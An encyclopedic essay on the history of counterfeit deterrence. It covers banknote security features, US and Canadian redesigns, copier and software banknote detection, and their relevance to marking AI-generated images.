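# Counterfeit deterrence in colour copiers, scanners and printers as a model for tracing AI-generated forgeries

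## How copying technology changed forgery, and three ways to respond

Counterfeit deterrence means making banknotes and other valuable documents hard to forge, and forgers easier to catch. For most of its history it relied on fine engraving, unusual paper and a printing process that few people could afford. In the 1980s and 1990s colour copiers, and then scanners and home printers, weakened those protections. Central banks responded by redesigning their notes, and equipment makers changed their machines. Some copiers, scanners, printers and image editors now contain banknote detection, software that recognises a banknote and stops it from being processed. Many colour laser printers also add tracking dots to each page, faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number and often the date and time.

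AI image generators have since made it easy to fake a much wider range of things, from news photographs to shop receipts. In response, companies hide marks in generated images or attach signed records of where a file came from, and lawmakers require labels. These remedies look similar to the banknote measures, which have been used for decades and are a natural comparison. The comparison is imperfect because few people ever rewrote the software in their copier, while anyone who downloads an image generator can alter it.

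### When forgery needed a press

The main protection of a US banknote is a printing process called intaglio. An engraver cuts lines into a metal plate, the printer fills the lines with ink and wipes the surface clean, and a press forces paper into the grooves to pull out the ink. The presses weigh 57 tons each and apply up to 20 tons of pressure, according to *The Buck Starts Here* by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the agency that prints US currency. The dried ink stands slightly above the surface and feels like fine sandpaper. The paper is a mix of cotton and linen with red and blue fibres scattered through it, and only the Bureau may legally possess it.

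Making banknotes hard to copy is an old defence. Invention & Technology's *Illegal Tender*, a history of American counterfeiting, credits the Massachusetts inventor Jacob Perkins, who by 1804 had worked out most of a method for engraving softened steel, hardening it and transferring the design exactly from one plate to the next. A copper plate wore out after about 5,000 impressions, but Perkins's steel plates lasted for up to 30,000, so the notes stayed crisp and looked alike. Good engraving did not stop forgery by itself, because a feature that is hard to copy only protects people who know to look for it. By the Civil War more than 1,600 American banks were issuing at least 7,000 kinds of note, far too many for any shopkeeper to learn, and by even conservative estimates a third to a half of the country's currency was counterfeit.

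Twentieth-century forgers mostly photographed a note, made printing plates from the photograph and ran them on an offset press, which lays ink flat on the page. The resulting notes looked about right but felt wrong. This method took skill and money. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier* (2000) explains that forgers had to print a great deal of money to recover their costs and then had to get rid of it, which left a trail forward to whoever laundered the notes and back to whoever sold the special ink and paper. The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, followed those trails with great success. In 1991 it seized $87 million in fake notes before they entered circulation. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) gives two figures for the amount that reached the American public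 that year, $15.1 million and $17.1 million.

### From the copier to the desktop

The first colour copiers appeared in the 1970s, but were very expensive and could not resolve the engraving on a banknote. By the mid-1980s the Treasury expected this to change, and it asked the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science and engineering, to assess the threat.

The Council's 1985 report called the danger "great", mainly because it expected good colour copiers and scanner-printer combinations to spread within five years. It warned that a broader base of counterfeiters could create "an intractable enforcement problem" and recommended that the Treasury start redesigning the currency at once. A second report in 1987 repeated the advice and added that a new note should carry several protections based on different physical principles, since a single advance in copying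 was unlikely to defeat all of them. The National Research Council reprinted both sets of conclusions in 1993, when a new committee found them as relevant as before. By then, American notes had only two of the new protections, a plastic security thread and very small lettering, and only about half of the $50 and $100 notes had the thread.

The 1993 committee had much better market data than its predecessors. In 1985, two companies sold colour copiers, at more than $40,000 each. By 1992, 21 companies made colour copiers and printers, and by 1993 one copier that used toner, as ordinary office machines do, cost $13,500. Ink-jet and heat-transfer copiers cost $9,000 to $10,000, and the committee expected their price to fall to between $5,000 and $7,000 within a year or two. About 30,000 colour copiers were in use in the United States in 1992, and the number was forecast to reach 110,000 by 1996.

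Printers worried the committee more. A colour laser printer for small offices had just come out at $12,500, but a basic ink-jet or heat-transfer printer already cost $1,000 or less, and a reasonably good scanner a few hundred dollars. American buyers had installed 121,000 colour printers of these newer kinds in 1991, and the forecast was 644,000 for 1993 and nearly 2.5 million for 1995. The committee estimated that about 4.9 million colour printers would be attached to personal computers in the United States by 1995, when a home system with scanner, computer and printer might cost about $2,500.

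Computers also let forgers split the job into stages, which copiers could not. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) describes these stages as capturing the image, correcting it and printing it, and different people can do each one. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeit specialist at the Secret Service, showed a congressional subcommittee how little this took. She had downloaded pictures of both sides of a note from the internet, and she rearranged a few digits to make a new serial number and pressed print, according to the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998). Her laptop had cost about $3,500, her scanner $129 and her printer $350. The total was more than the committee had forecast, but most of it was for the computer, which many families already owned for other reasons, and the scanner and printer added less than $500.

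Cheap equipment removed the need for large print runs. In a letter to the commission that sets federal sentencing guidelines, the Department of the Treasury (1998) complained that people used ink-jet printers to make notes as they needed them and kept no stock. These cases rarely involved more than $2,000 in seized notes. Because the guidelines based punishment largely on the amount seized, many offenders could expect probation or a short sentence.

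The 1993 committee was right about the direction of the trend, but one of its projections was far too high. Counterfeits made on copiers and printers had totalled $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The committee projected that the amount would double every year, reaching $1.6 billion to $2 billion in 2000, though it added that somebody would surely act before then. The Boston Fed put the actual figure for 2000 at $72 million, just under 40 percent of all counterfeit US currency.

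### Why the casual forger came first

The National Research Council committee ranked amateurs as the greatest threat, even though about 90 percent of counterfeit US notes in 1993 still came from printing presses, because amateurs are harder to detect. Professionals print in volume, buy unusual supplies and work with many other people, all of which give investigators leads, while someone who copies a few notes after work leaves almost none. The committee expected such people to be so numerous and scattered that they would be "virtually impossible to track".

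The earliest figures on ink-jet forgery were consistent with this. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 separate, apparently unrelated cases. Only a few ink-jet notes had appeared before then. The cases produced 2,283 notes with a total face value of just over $66,000. Forgers copied the $20 note most often, in 115 cases, and in 41 of those the forger had passed only one or two notes.

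The Council's 1985 study had concluded that some ordinary people would counterfeit money if they had the opportunity, saw little risk of being caught, badly needed money for a while and thought of the crime as harmless. The 1993 committee imagined an office worker who needs a few hundred dollars and is alone with the colour copier at the end of the day. As evidence it cited a survey in which 40 percent of Americans over the age of ten had taped music at home in the past year. The committee admitted that the analogy was far from perfect, and it is weak, because people taped music for themselves, while a counterfeiter has to get someone else to accept the note. The better argument was that few people inspect their money, and those who find a fake have a reason to keep quiet, because the Secret Service confiscates it without compensation.

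Later experience supports part of this. Small-time forgers turned out to be easier to catch than the committee feared, because they had to spend the notes in person. The Boston Fed describes three young men who each bought a hamburger at the same McDonald's with a home-made $20 bill. The three fakes ended up in one drawer, the cashier remembered one of the buyers, and police arrested the group almost at once. A federal prosecutor in Boston said much the same of young offenders in general, though prosecutors see only the offenders who are caught. But the Secret Service seized a smaller share of domestic counterfeits before anyone spent them, down from 70 percent in 1995 to 26 percent in 2000, so a shopkeeper had usually lost money before the investigation began.

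The committee sorted counterfeiters into three classes by skill and resources. In 2006, a successor committee used five classes. It separated professionals from governments that forge another country's money, and added a group that uses no digital equipment. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Class in 1993 | Class in 2006 | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Primitive | Alters real notes by hand, for example by pasting on a higher number |
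| I: opportunistic | Hobbyist | Scanner, copier or printer already at home or work |
| II: petty | Petty criminal | The same equipment, plus special inks and papers |
| III: professional | Professional criminal | Offset presses, trained printers, a distribution network |
| III: professional, with state backing | State-sponsored | The same processes that the genuine issuer uses |

The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) kept the five classes but renamed the hobbyist an "opportunist", a term closer to the 1993 idea. For most purposes it is enough to distinguish casual forgers from determined ones. A casual forger has ordinary equipment and no special skill, and forges because it is easy. A determined forger will learn, spend money or change tools to get past a safeguard.

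Skill and determination do not always go with criminal intent. The 1993 committee worried about hackers who might counterfeit for the challenge and share their methods over computer networks, and it thought that deterring them would require the same countermeasures as deterring petty criminals. The 1985 report had already concluded that one good obstacle would normally defeat a casual forger, but that no single obstacle would permanently stop a skilled professional.

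### Three places to put the obstacle

The oldest response is to make the genuine item hard to imitate. A watermark, for example, is a variation in the thickness of the paper that shows when someone holds the note up to the light. No copier, however good, can reproduce it by putting ink on the surface of ordinary paper. This method requires nothing from equipment makers, but it relies heavily on the public, because it works only when the person taking the money checks.

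Another response is to make the tool refuse to copy. The Boston Fed reported that some office copiers in 2000 contained a chip that recognised currency. If someone tried to copy a note, the machine produced a black sheet and then stayed out of use until a technician reset it. This prevents the forgery, so nobody has to detect it. But it works only if the original carries something the copier's software is set up to find, either a special pattern or a design already stored in the machine. The first such systems stored the designs of a limited number of banknotes, according to the National Research Council in 1993, and any other note would have been copied like an ordinary page.

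The third response is to make the tool put an identifying mark on its output. The same Boston Fed article mentions a copier that embedded a microscopic serial number in every copy, so that the Secret Service could trace a fake to the machine that made it. The machine adds the number without checking what it is copying, so this works for concert tickets as well as banknotes. The forger still gets a usable fake, and the number helps investigators only after someone has noticed the fake and they have found out who owns the machine. The number may also deter people who know about it. Dennis Lynch, who ran the Secret Service's counterfeit division, told the 1998 hearing that copier makers added these codes voluntarily and that they had been "quite effective", but he gave no figures.

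Both changes to the machine work better against casual forgers than determined ones. By 2006 the National Research Council thought that copy protection might deter opportunists, but that anyone with real criminal intent could find a way round it online.

### When there is no original to copy

An AI image generator typically works from a written description. Most downloadable generators start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). A forger who wants a photograph of a flooded kitchen for an insurance claim needs neither a flooded kitchen nor an existing photograph of one. There is no original to scan, so the software has no mark to find. The exception is when a user uploads a picture to edit or imitate, which many generators allow. Signing the output carries over more easily from copiers,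 because a generator can add a mark to every image regardless of its content.

Whether the mark stays there depends on who runs the software. A hosted generator runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can add a mark to each image before sending it to the user. Anyone can download an open-weight generator's trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, and run or alter the model on their own machine. The same model can come in both forms. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) offers both a hosted service and a download, and the download includes a version meant for users to train further. Some open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, run on consumer graphics cards, according to a report on its release by the news site gen-ai.news (2026). Licences for such models often restrict commercial use, but this is unlikely to deter a forger.

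Manufacturers have less control over a colour copier than over a hosted AI generator, but much more than over an open-weight one. The owner keeps the copier at home or in the office, but the software that refuses to copy banknotes or prints serial numbers is built in, and removing it takes more effort than most people would make to copy a $20 bill.

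## Redesigning banknotes so that copies look wrong

The United States added its first protections against colour copying in series 1990, about five years after the National Research Council had urged a redesign. The notes looked much the same as before, but a strip of metal-coated polyester ran through the paper, less than two millimetres wide and printed with "USA" and the note's value. The country's name was also printed repeatedly around the portrait, in letters so small that they looked like a thin line without a magnifier. The strip appeared first in the $100 note, followed by the $50, $20 and $10.

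The thread remained more effective than the tiny lettering as copiers improved, according to the National Research Council's 1993 committee. The lettering worked only while copiers were too coarse to reproduce it, and sharper machines were already coming onto the market. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing could not switch to smaller letters because these were about as fine as its intaglio presses could print. Sharper copiers are no better at reproducing the thread, which lies inside the paper and does not show on the surface.

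### What a copier misses

A copier or scanner shines light on a page and records the light reflected at one fixed angle as a grid of samples. A printer then lays ink or toner on ordinary paper. Banknote designers look for features that this process leaves out.

A copier records reflected light, so it misses features that show only when light passes through the paper. These include the watermark and the printing on the thread, which anyone can check by holding the note up to a window. Giving each denomination its own watermark also helps people detect another kind of forgery. Some forgers bleach a low-value note and print a higher value on the genuine paper, but the watermark then doesn't match the printed value.

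Colour-shifting ink relies on the copier's fixed angle of view. The ink contains flakes about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, each made of several layers. Light reflects from the front and the back of a transparent layer, and the two reflections reinforce each other at some wavelengths and cancel at others. They reinforce each other, roughly, when

$$2\,n\,d\,\cos\theta = m\lambda$$

where *d* is the layer's thickness, *n* is its refractive index (a measure of how much it slows light), *θ* is the angle of the light inside the layer, measured from the perpendicular, *λ* is the wavelength and *m* is any whole number. Tilting the note increases *θ*, which makes the reinforced wavelength shorter. One typical recipe in the committee's report has a layer of magnesium fluoride 400 nanometres thick, with a refractive index of about 1.38. Seen straight on, it reflects most strongly at about 550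 nanometres, which is green. At 45 degrees the peak moves to about 475 nanometres, which is blue. A copier records only one of these colours, and the copy stays that colour at every angle. Manufacturers make the flakes by depositing thin films in a vacuum, which few forgers could do, and in 1993 the ink cost about a hundred times as much as ordinary intaglio ink.

Fine-line patterns can copy badly because a scanner samples the note on a grid. If a note has 290 lines to the inch and a scanner takes 300 samples to the inch, the scanner gets barely one sample per line, and each sample lands at a slightly different point between one line and the next. The recorded image therefore contains broad bands, ten to the inch (300 minus 290), that are not on the note. Engineers call this effect aliasing, and printers call the bands moiré. A single line spacing would work against only some machines, so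 the committee favoured designs with varied spacing, such as concentric rings that get closer together towards the edge, because some part of the pattern will produce bands on almost any scanner. The committee thought these designs could work against machines sampling at 1,800 dots per inch or more.

A forger can avoid moiré by blurring the image before the scanner samples it, but enough blur to remove the bands also ruins the rest of the copy. The committee expected this to stop casual forgers but not professionals, who could get sharper equipment. It also expected copier makers to build in better filters eventually, because moiré spoils ordinary copies too.

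The oldest protection is the feel of intaglio printing, which leaves ink raised about 0.02 millimetres above the paper, while copiers and printers leave a nearly flat surface. The committee reported that shops caught many counterfeits by touch, although the difference is harder to feel on a worn note.

Forgers can still imitate these features. The committee distinguished copying a feature from simulating it, which means making something good enough to fool an ordinary person. A forger can draw a white line for the thread, or print a fake one on thin paper and glue it on, and can imitate a watermark by printing with a greasy substance. The main protection is that simulation takes time, often for every note.

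### Scoring the features

The 1993 committee considered more than forty kinds of feature. As the National Research Council describes the method, the committee rated each one high, medium or low on eight factors, in two groups:

| Resistance to forgery | Practicality |
|---|---|
| How easily an ordinary person can recognise it | Whether the Bureau can obtain it while keeping it out of other hands |
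| How well it resists copying, now and with expected machines | Added cost per note |
| How hard it is to simulate | Durability |
| How easily a machine can read it | Cost of new equipment |

When a feature received a low rating, the committee asked whether more development could fix the weakness and, if not, whether the feature could usefully support another one. It dropped features that failed both tests and postponed those for which it lacked information on cost or durability. Its benchmark for a reasonable price was the security thread, which added 1.3 cents to a note when printing cost about 3 cents a note in total.

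Holograms show how the ratings worked. No copier can reproduce one, and people notice them, but crumpling and washing damaged the samples that the Bureau tested on banknotes. A worn hologram is also easy to fake. The committee left holograms for later and recommended that the Bureau choose from colour-shifting ink, moiré patterns, watermarks in a fixed position, a thread that varies by denomination, and dot patterns that change shade when copied.

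The National Research Council committee did not rank these features, partly because it lacked detailed information on how hard they would be to introduce. It also thought that no single feature would be adequate, even against casual forgers. If a note had one dominant feature, forgers could concentrate on it and people might check nothing else. The committee recommended using several features that each needed a different method to simulate. Learning to fake a thread doesn't help a forger fake colour-shifting ink, which adds another step to every note. The aim was to make the work so tedious that casual forgers would give up and others would run a higher risk of being caught. The committee admitted that a patient forger could eventually simulate any combination. It also warned against announcing too many features, since people would not remember them.

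The weakness of this exercise is that the ratings were expert judgements. The physics behind them was sound, but the committee found "very little evidence of quantitative effectiveness", even though most of its candidates were already in use somewhere in the world. Central banks could count the fakes they found but had no way to measure how many forgeries had been deterred.

### The American redesigns

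The Treasury followed much of this advice. It introduced the new design one denomination at a time, starting with the $100 in 1996, according to Coin World's *OIG report on BEP includes update on redesign schedule* (2021). The notes had a watermark, colour-shifting ink, fine lines behind a larger, off-centre portrait, and a thread whose position varied by denomination.

The next series, called NexGen, began with the $20 in 2003 and the $50 in 2004. Its most obvious change was background colour, which helps people tell notes apart. But the 1993 committee had thought colour a weak protection by itself because colour printers were so good. The Federal Reserve Board's *U.S. Treasury and Federal Reserve Announce Plans for Redesigned Notes* described a policy of improving the currency every seven to ten years.

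In 2007 a new National Research Council committee predicted that casual forgers would eventually be able to reproduce anything visible in reflected light, and recommended features that depend on special materials. The current $100 note has such a feature, a blue ribbon woven into the paper and covered in tiny lenses. The bells and numerals on the ribbon appear to move when someone tilts the note. According to Richards, a product manager at a company that makes cash-handling machines, this 2013 redesign was the last major change.

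The dates for the next series come from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign*.

| Note | First redesign | Current design | Next design (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2000 | 2008 | 2032 |
| $10 | 2000 | 2006 | 2026 |
| $20 | 1998 | 2003 | 2030 |
| $50 | 1997 | 2004 | 2028 |
| $100 | 1996 | 2013 | 2034 |

If the Bureau keeps to this schedule, every denomination will have gone at least 20 years between redesigns, and the $20 will have gone 27, far longer than the seven to ten years. The 1993 committee advised the reverse order, starting with the large notes because they attract forgers most and stay in circulation longest. The $100 may come last because it has the most recent design, but the Bureau says only that the order takes account of risk and counterfeiting.

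The new $10 note is behind schedule, as the original target for producing it was 2020. It will carry a raised mark to help blind people identify it, which the Treasury is adding because of a court order. In March 2026 the American Council of the Blind's *Accessible Currency Update* (2026) said the Bureau was on track to print the note that year. Mitchell reported in June, in *BEP's Long Term Transformation*, that the first note of the series, now called Catalyst, would come out later in the year. The series keeps the cotton and linen paper, intaglio, watermarks and tiny lettering.

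The new $10 will reach relatively few tills. The Federal Reserve Board's *2027 Federal Reserve Note Print Order* (2026) calls for at most 198 million $10 notes, compared with at least 806 million $20 notes and more than a billion $100 notes. The portrait on the $20 has also been disputed, and the Treasury no longer plans to put the anti-slavery campaigner Harriet Tubman on the note, according to *Trump administration puts plan for Harriet Tubman $20 bill on ice* (Ward and Lawder, 2026).

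### Canada's surge and recovery

Counterfeiting can rise sharply when forgers' methods improve faster than banknote security. In Canada, the number of counterfeit notes passed rose nearly sixfold, from about 94,000 in 2000 to 552,700 in 2004. The central bank blamed ink-jet printers and colour copiers for most of them.

Some of the damage came from a single operation in Windsor, Ontario, where forgers put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation in July 2001, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*. The number may be too high, or the notes may have surfaced over several years, because only about 46,600 fake $100 notes turned up nationwide in 2001. Even if the 63,000 figure is right, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 $100 notes were fake. But soon after the news broke, 15 percent of retailers between Windsor and Montreal put up signs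 refusing $100 notes, and shops elsewhere in Canada did the same. Many still refused them five years later.

The retailers had some reason to be nervous, because no central bank refunds counterfeits. The Bank of Canada calculated that a grocery store with a profit margin of 1 to 2 percent would have to sell $5,000 to $10,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note. But refusing the largest note did little about counterfeiting as a whole. By 2002 more than half of all counterfeits were $10 notes, and in 2004 almost two-thirds were $20 notes.

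The Bank had been issuing a new series since January 2001, beginning with the $10. The first versions of the $10 and $5 lacked the holographic stripe that the Bank put on the $20, $50 and $100 in 2004, and fakes of the $10 rose from about 41,000 in 2001 to 159,000 in 2003. The Bank reissued the $10 with the stripe in May 2005, and the number of fakes fell by 61 percent the following year. Counterfeit $20 notes fell by more than half in 2005, the first full year of the new $20. The timing suggests that the stripe helped, although these totals combine fakes of the old and new notes.

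The new notes cost about 9 cents each to make, up from 6.5 cents. The Bank's total spending on currency, which included teaching businesses, the public and the police how to spot fakes, rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006.

The table shows the number of counterfeits passed per million genuine notes in circulation. The 2004 and 2007 rates come from the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and the 2005 and 2006 rates come from the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. The 2009 and 2010 rates come from later Bank of Canada publications, with the 2010 rate taken from *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). The 2021 rate comes from *Counterfeit currency*, an article in the Canadian police magazine Blue Line.

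| Year | Counterfeits per million genuine notes | Changes to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 470 | New $20, $50 and $100 with holographic stripe |
| 2005 | 326 | Stripe added to the $10 |
| 2006 | 221 | Stripe added to the $5 |
| July 2007 | 133 | None |
| 2009 | 45 | None |
| 2010 | 35 | Last year before plastic notes |
| 2021 | 7 | Plastic notes in general use |

Counterfeiting in Canada peaked in 2004, at about one counterfeit for every 2,100 genuine notes. The Bank of Canada admitted that very few other countries had rates close to Canada's between 2004 and 2006.

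The Bank had hoped to get below 100 per million by 2009 and easily did so. It attributed the early part of the fall to more secure notes, police raids on counterfeiting operations, tougher courts and better checking by retailers. These happened at about the same time, so the national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

Canada then replaced its paper notes with plastic (polymer) ones between 2011 and 2013. Polymer notes have transparent windows, which an ordinary printer cannot make. The 1993 committee had advised the United States against plastic. It argued that anyone can buy thin plastic sheet, whereas the government controls banknote paper, and that a layered paper note could provide most of plastic's benefits. Polymer worked well in Canada, but the counterfeiting rate had already fallen by more than 90 percent before the first plastic note came out. Forgers also imitated the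 windows. Some cut windows out of real $5 notes and pasted them onto fake $50 and $100 notes, according to Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers*.

Counterfeiting has recently started to rise again. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* lists 62,418 counterfeits passed in 2014, 16,445 in 2015 and 42,204 in 2025, though the RCMP described the last figure as provisional in February 2026. The counterfeit count and rate for 2021 imply that Canada had about 2.5 billion notes in circulation that year. If that number hasn't changed, the 2025 total is about 17 per million notes, still below the Bank's ceiling of 30. The Western Standard reports that a new $20 note, due in early 2027, will combine three-dimensional and moving images.

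### Whether anyone looks

All these features depend on the person taking the note to look or feel for them. In 1993 the National Research Council committee believed that most Americans did not know about the security thread or how to check it. The check involves holding a customer's money up to the light, which is slightly rude, and the committee thought that the public and cashiers were reluctant to do it. It cited no experiment, so this was an informed impression.

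Forgers' experience supports this. About 18 months after the thread appeared, a skilled counterfeiter spent a note with a fake thread pasted on. Neither that note nor the few other imitations found by then would have survived a close look, but people accepted them. Familiarity matters too. Fake American notes are easier to pass in Canada than fake Canadian ones because people there know American notes less well, according to RCMP comments relayed by Coin World.

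These findings are a reason to use features that people notice without trying. Cashiers touch every note, so checking the feel of the paper and ink takes no extra time. They can check colour-shifting ink just by tilting the note, but they have to know about it, and the patch of ink must be large enough to see. The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that whether people detect a fake depends on the kind of transaction and their training as well as on the feature. A bank teller counting a deposit has more time to check each note than a busy bartender does.

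Central banks have responded partly with training. The Bank of Canada credited better checking by retailers with some of the fall in counterfeiting, but did not say how much checking had improved. In the United States, the Bureau normally shows a new design to the public six to eight months before issue. This gives cashiers time to learn it, and the Bureau thinks a longer period would help forgers and confuse people. Old notes also stay in use for years, and in the United States they remain legal tender, so a forger can copy an older design that lacks the latest features.

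Machines can do some of the checking instead. The 1993 committee suggested lit panels and mounted magnifiers at shop tills, as well as sensors that cost less than a credit-card terminal. It thought customers would accept them because they already accepted card checks. In 2007 its successor expected more cash handlers to use simple tools such as penlights. Digital signatures depend even more on machines, since only software can check them.

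More than 10 million machines now handle American notes, and each type has to recognise a new design before the public starts using it. The Bureau gives manufacturers samples in advance. In 2007 the National Research Council suggested giving them test notes much earlier, while the Bureau was still developing a feature, with precautions to keep the details secret. Machines do not skip checks out of boredom or embarrassment, as people might, but they check only the features they were built to check. Some early note readers tested for metal where the security thread should be, and a forger could fool them with a strip of metal or wire.

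## Banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image software

Banknote detection stops a forger from making a copy, whereas a note reader in a shop checks money after the forger has made it. Two separate systems do this. Many colour copiers detect the five-circle pattern, an arrangement of small rings printed on the note. Image editors, scanners and home printers use the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which a group of central banks developed later. This software detects a signal hidden in the note's artwork.

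### From whole banknotes to a common mark

Canon had a working detector by 1993. A Popular Science article from April of that year, which a mailing-list user called a2 reposted as *Future Copy*, describes a Canon official trying to copy a Japanese banknote. The copier sounded an alarm and printed a black rectangle where the note should have been. The technology resembled that in vending machines, which take notes one at a time through a slot, but Canon's copier could find a note at any angle among other papers. The official said that a copier with a phone connection could call the police. Canon could also now offer two-sided copying, which it had previously left off its colour copiers.

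The Japanese electronics company Omron patented a different approach in Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues' *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (1998). The patent starts from the problems of an older device for colour copiers that scanned each page four times. The older device used the first three passes to look for a banknote. It found the rough position of the note's watermark, then the note's edges and angle, and then checked whether a red seal was in the right place. If the seal was there, the copier blacked out the image or stopped working on the fourth pass.

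This was slow, and it could not work in copiers that scanned a page only once. A damaged note could distort the measurements. Like other early detectors, the device relied on stored designs, so someone had to update the copier whenever a new note came out.

Omron's solution was to print the same kind of coded pattern on every document that needed protection. The patent covers share certificates and other securities as well as money. A copier would then need to look for only that pattern, and it would recognise a new banknote from the day of issue. This moved much of the work from the copier maker to the issuer, which had to add the pattern to its designs, and it left notes already in circulation unprotected.

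Central banks were working with the copier industry on the same idea. In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, had set up a study group on copiers and scanners with European banknote printers and Australia. A. Armand of the Banque de France, who chaired its steering committee, reported its progress to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. According to Armand (1995), Omron had developed a "common mark" system for the Japanese copier makers' association, whose members made all the world's colour copiers. The study group expected new machines to have the system from August 1996. The drawbacks it saw were that notes would need a redesign and that people might get round the system if they learned what the mark was for.

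The group therefore wanted copiers to have a second detector that worked on a different principle. Banknote paper would contain fibres that the copier could sense with microwaves. Forgers would struggle to defeat two different systems by trial and error, and an issuer could add the fibres without changing the note's design. But the manufacturers had never used microwaves in copiers and worried about compatibility. According to minutes circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), which provided the group's secretariat, the developers had switched to radio waves by June 1998 but still had to convince the manufacturers.

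The common mark was more successful. According to the 1998 minutes, euro notes would carry it, and the study group owned the marks themselves, so any company with image-recognition technology could develop its own detector. The United States and Japan had planned since at least July 1995 to use Omron's system with marks reserved for their own currencies. The minutes in Ferguson's *ACD Steering Committee Meeting* (1995) record that other members were uneasy about this.

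### How a copier finds the five-circle pattern

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified the pattern without inside information. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) described five circles, each about 1 millimetre across, that appeared on many recent banknotes, usually in yellow but often in green or orange. Kuhn named the pattern after EUR, the currency code for the euro, and Orion, the constellation it resembles.

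Banknote designers hide the rings in the artwork. On one £20 note they looked like musical notation, and on euro notes they sat among the stars, according to a news report quoted in Clayton's *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* (2004). On the redesigned American $20, the rings are the zeros in the small yellow 20s scattered across the background.

Kuhn outlined three detection steps, the first of which is to isolate the colour channel in which the rings stand out. A scanner records the red, green and blue light from each point on the page. Yellow ink absorbs blue light but reflects red and green, so a yellow ring looks dark in the blue channel and almost disappears in the other two. Software can therefore detect the rings easily in the blue channel, even though people barely notice pale yellow on white paper.

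The copier then looks for rings of the right size with a matched filter, which slides a small template of a ring across the image and calculates a score at each position:

$$S(x,y)=\sum_{i,j} T(i,j)\,B(x+i,\,y+j)$$

Here *B* is the brightness of the blue channel and *T* is the template, with its average value subtracted so that blank paper scores zero. The score is high where the light and dark areas of the image line up with those in the template. A copier can calculate how big a ring should appear from its own resolution. At 400 dots per inch, a 1-millimetre ring is about 16 dots across. A ring also looks the same at any rotation, so one template is enough.

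Ordinary pages contain many small circles, so the last step is to test whether five of them have the right spacing. One way is to compare the ten distances between them with those in the stored pattern, allowing for small printing errors. Turning the page does not change these distances. Kuhn did not describe how copiers carry out this test. Omron's patent describes another method, which is to count the marks that lie along the outline of a given shape, calculate how well they fit, and then rotate a promising candidate against a reference pattern. Omron also suggests scattering dummy marks around the real ones to make the pattern harder for people to spot.

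Kuhn's Cambridge colleague Steven Murdoch confirmed that copiers used the rings. In *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), he reported that the copier tested refused items with the rings and copied items without them. Clayton likewise reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made a copier signal that it had found currency. Each report concerns a single copier, possibly the same one, so other models may behave differently.

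A copier like this refuses to copy a harmless page that carries the rings, because it detects the pattern and not the banknote itself. Some issuers therefore put the rings on cheques and other documents they do not want copied.

Clayton also mentioned a suggestion that the way groups of rings combine identifies the issuing bank, but reported no firm results. The American and Japanese plan for reserved marks fits this suggestion but does not confirm it.

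### A hidden signal for personal computers

In 1995 Armand's study group already thought that scanners connected to personal computers could become a bigger threat than copiers. A copier scans and prints in one operation, so a single check is enough, but on a computer a forger can change the image between the two steps. Digimarc's *Digital watermarking and banknotes*, a patent application based on American filings from 1998, proposed a new method partly because people could use image editors to get round the existing copy protection.

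Digimarc, an American company, specialised in digital watermarks, which are slight variations in an image that people overlook but software can measure and read as data. They are unrelated to the watermark in banknote paper. Digimarc had used them to show who owned videos and other material, and now proposed building them into the design of banknotes. Scanners, image editors and printers could each check for the mark, giving three chances to stop a forgery.

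The study group discussed the project in Stockholm in June 1998. Digimarc told the members that the software was very unlikely to report a banknote that wasn't there, because the mark contains digital information. A matching code is much less likely to occur by chance than a few circles. The members liked the idea but worried about hackers, the cost and how fast the software would spread. They had already paid for a first phase, due to end that November, and provisionally budgeted another $1.5 million for 1999. The system also might not be ready in time for the first euro notes, which were close to production.

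The central banks were also uneasy about depending on one company. The specification for the euro notes ruled out any feature that only one supplier could provide, and other companies were now developing digital watermarks. But Digimarc had adapted its existing technology, so it was harder to say which parts belonged to the central banks than with the common marks.

Two years later, the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) announced that the G10 governors had authorised the project's system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers and urged industry to adopt it. The study group became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), the group gave the software to manufacturers free of charge, and the Federal Reserve budgeted $2.9 million for counterfeit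 deterrence research in fiscal 2003.

The CDS was in use well before most people had heard of it. In *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a set of draft answers for the press, the central banks said that millions of devices already had it and that they expected tens of millions by the end of 2003, so the draft must be older than its 2008 date. It listed all the major ink-jet printer makers as partners and said they were introducing the measures gradually. The image editor Photoshop CS followed in October 2003. Its maker, Adobe, said it was not the first software company to include the CDS.

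### How users found out

The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature, and users took about three months to notice it. On 7 January 2004 Kevin Connor, who managed Photoshop, warned the Bank of Canada that complaints had started online. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), a message from a Federal Reserve official, includes his email, in which he wrote that the outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected". The banks had given Adobe material for journalists and phone calls but nothing suitable for an online forum, so Connor drafted a reply himself. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008) released this correspondence to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, after a freedom of information request.

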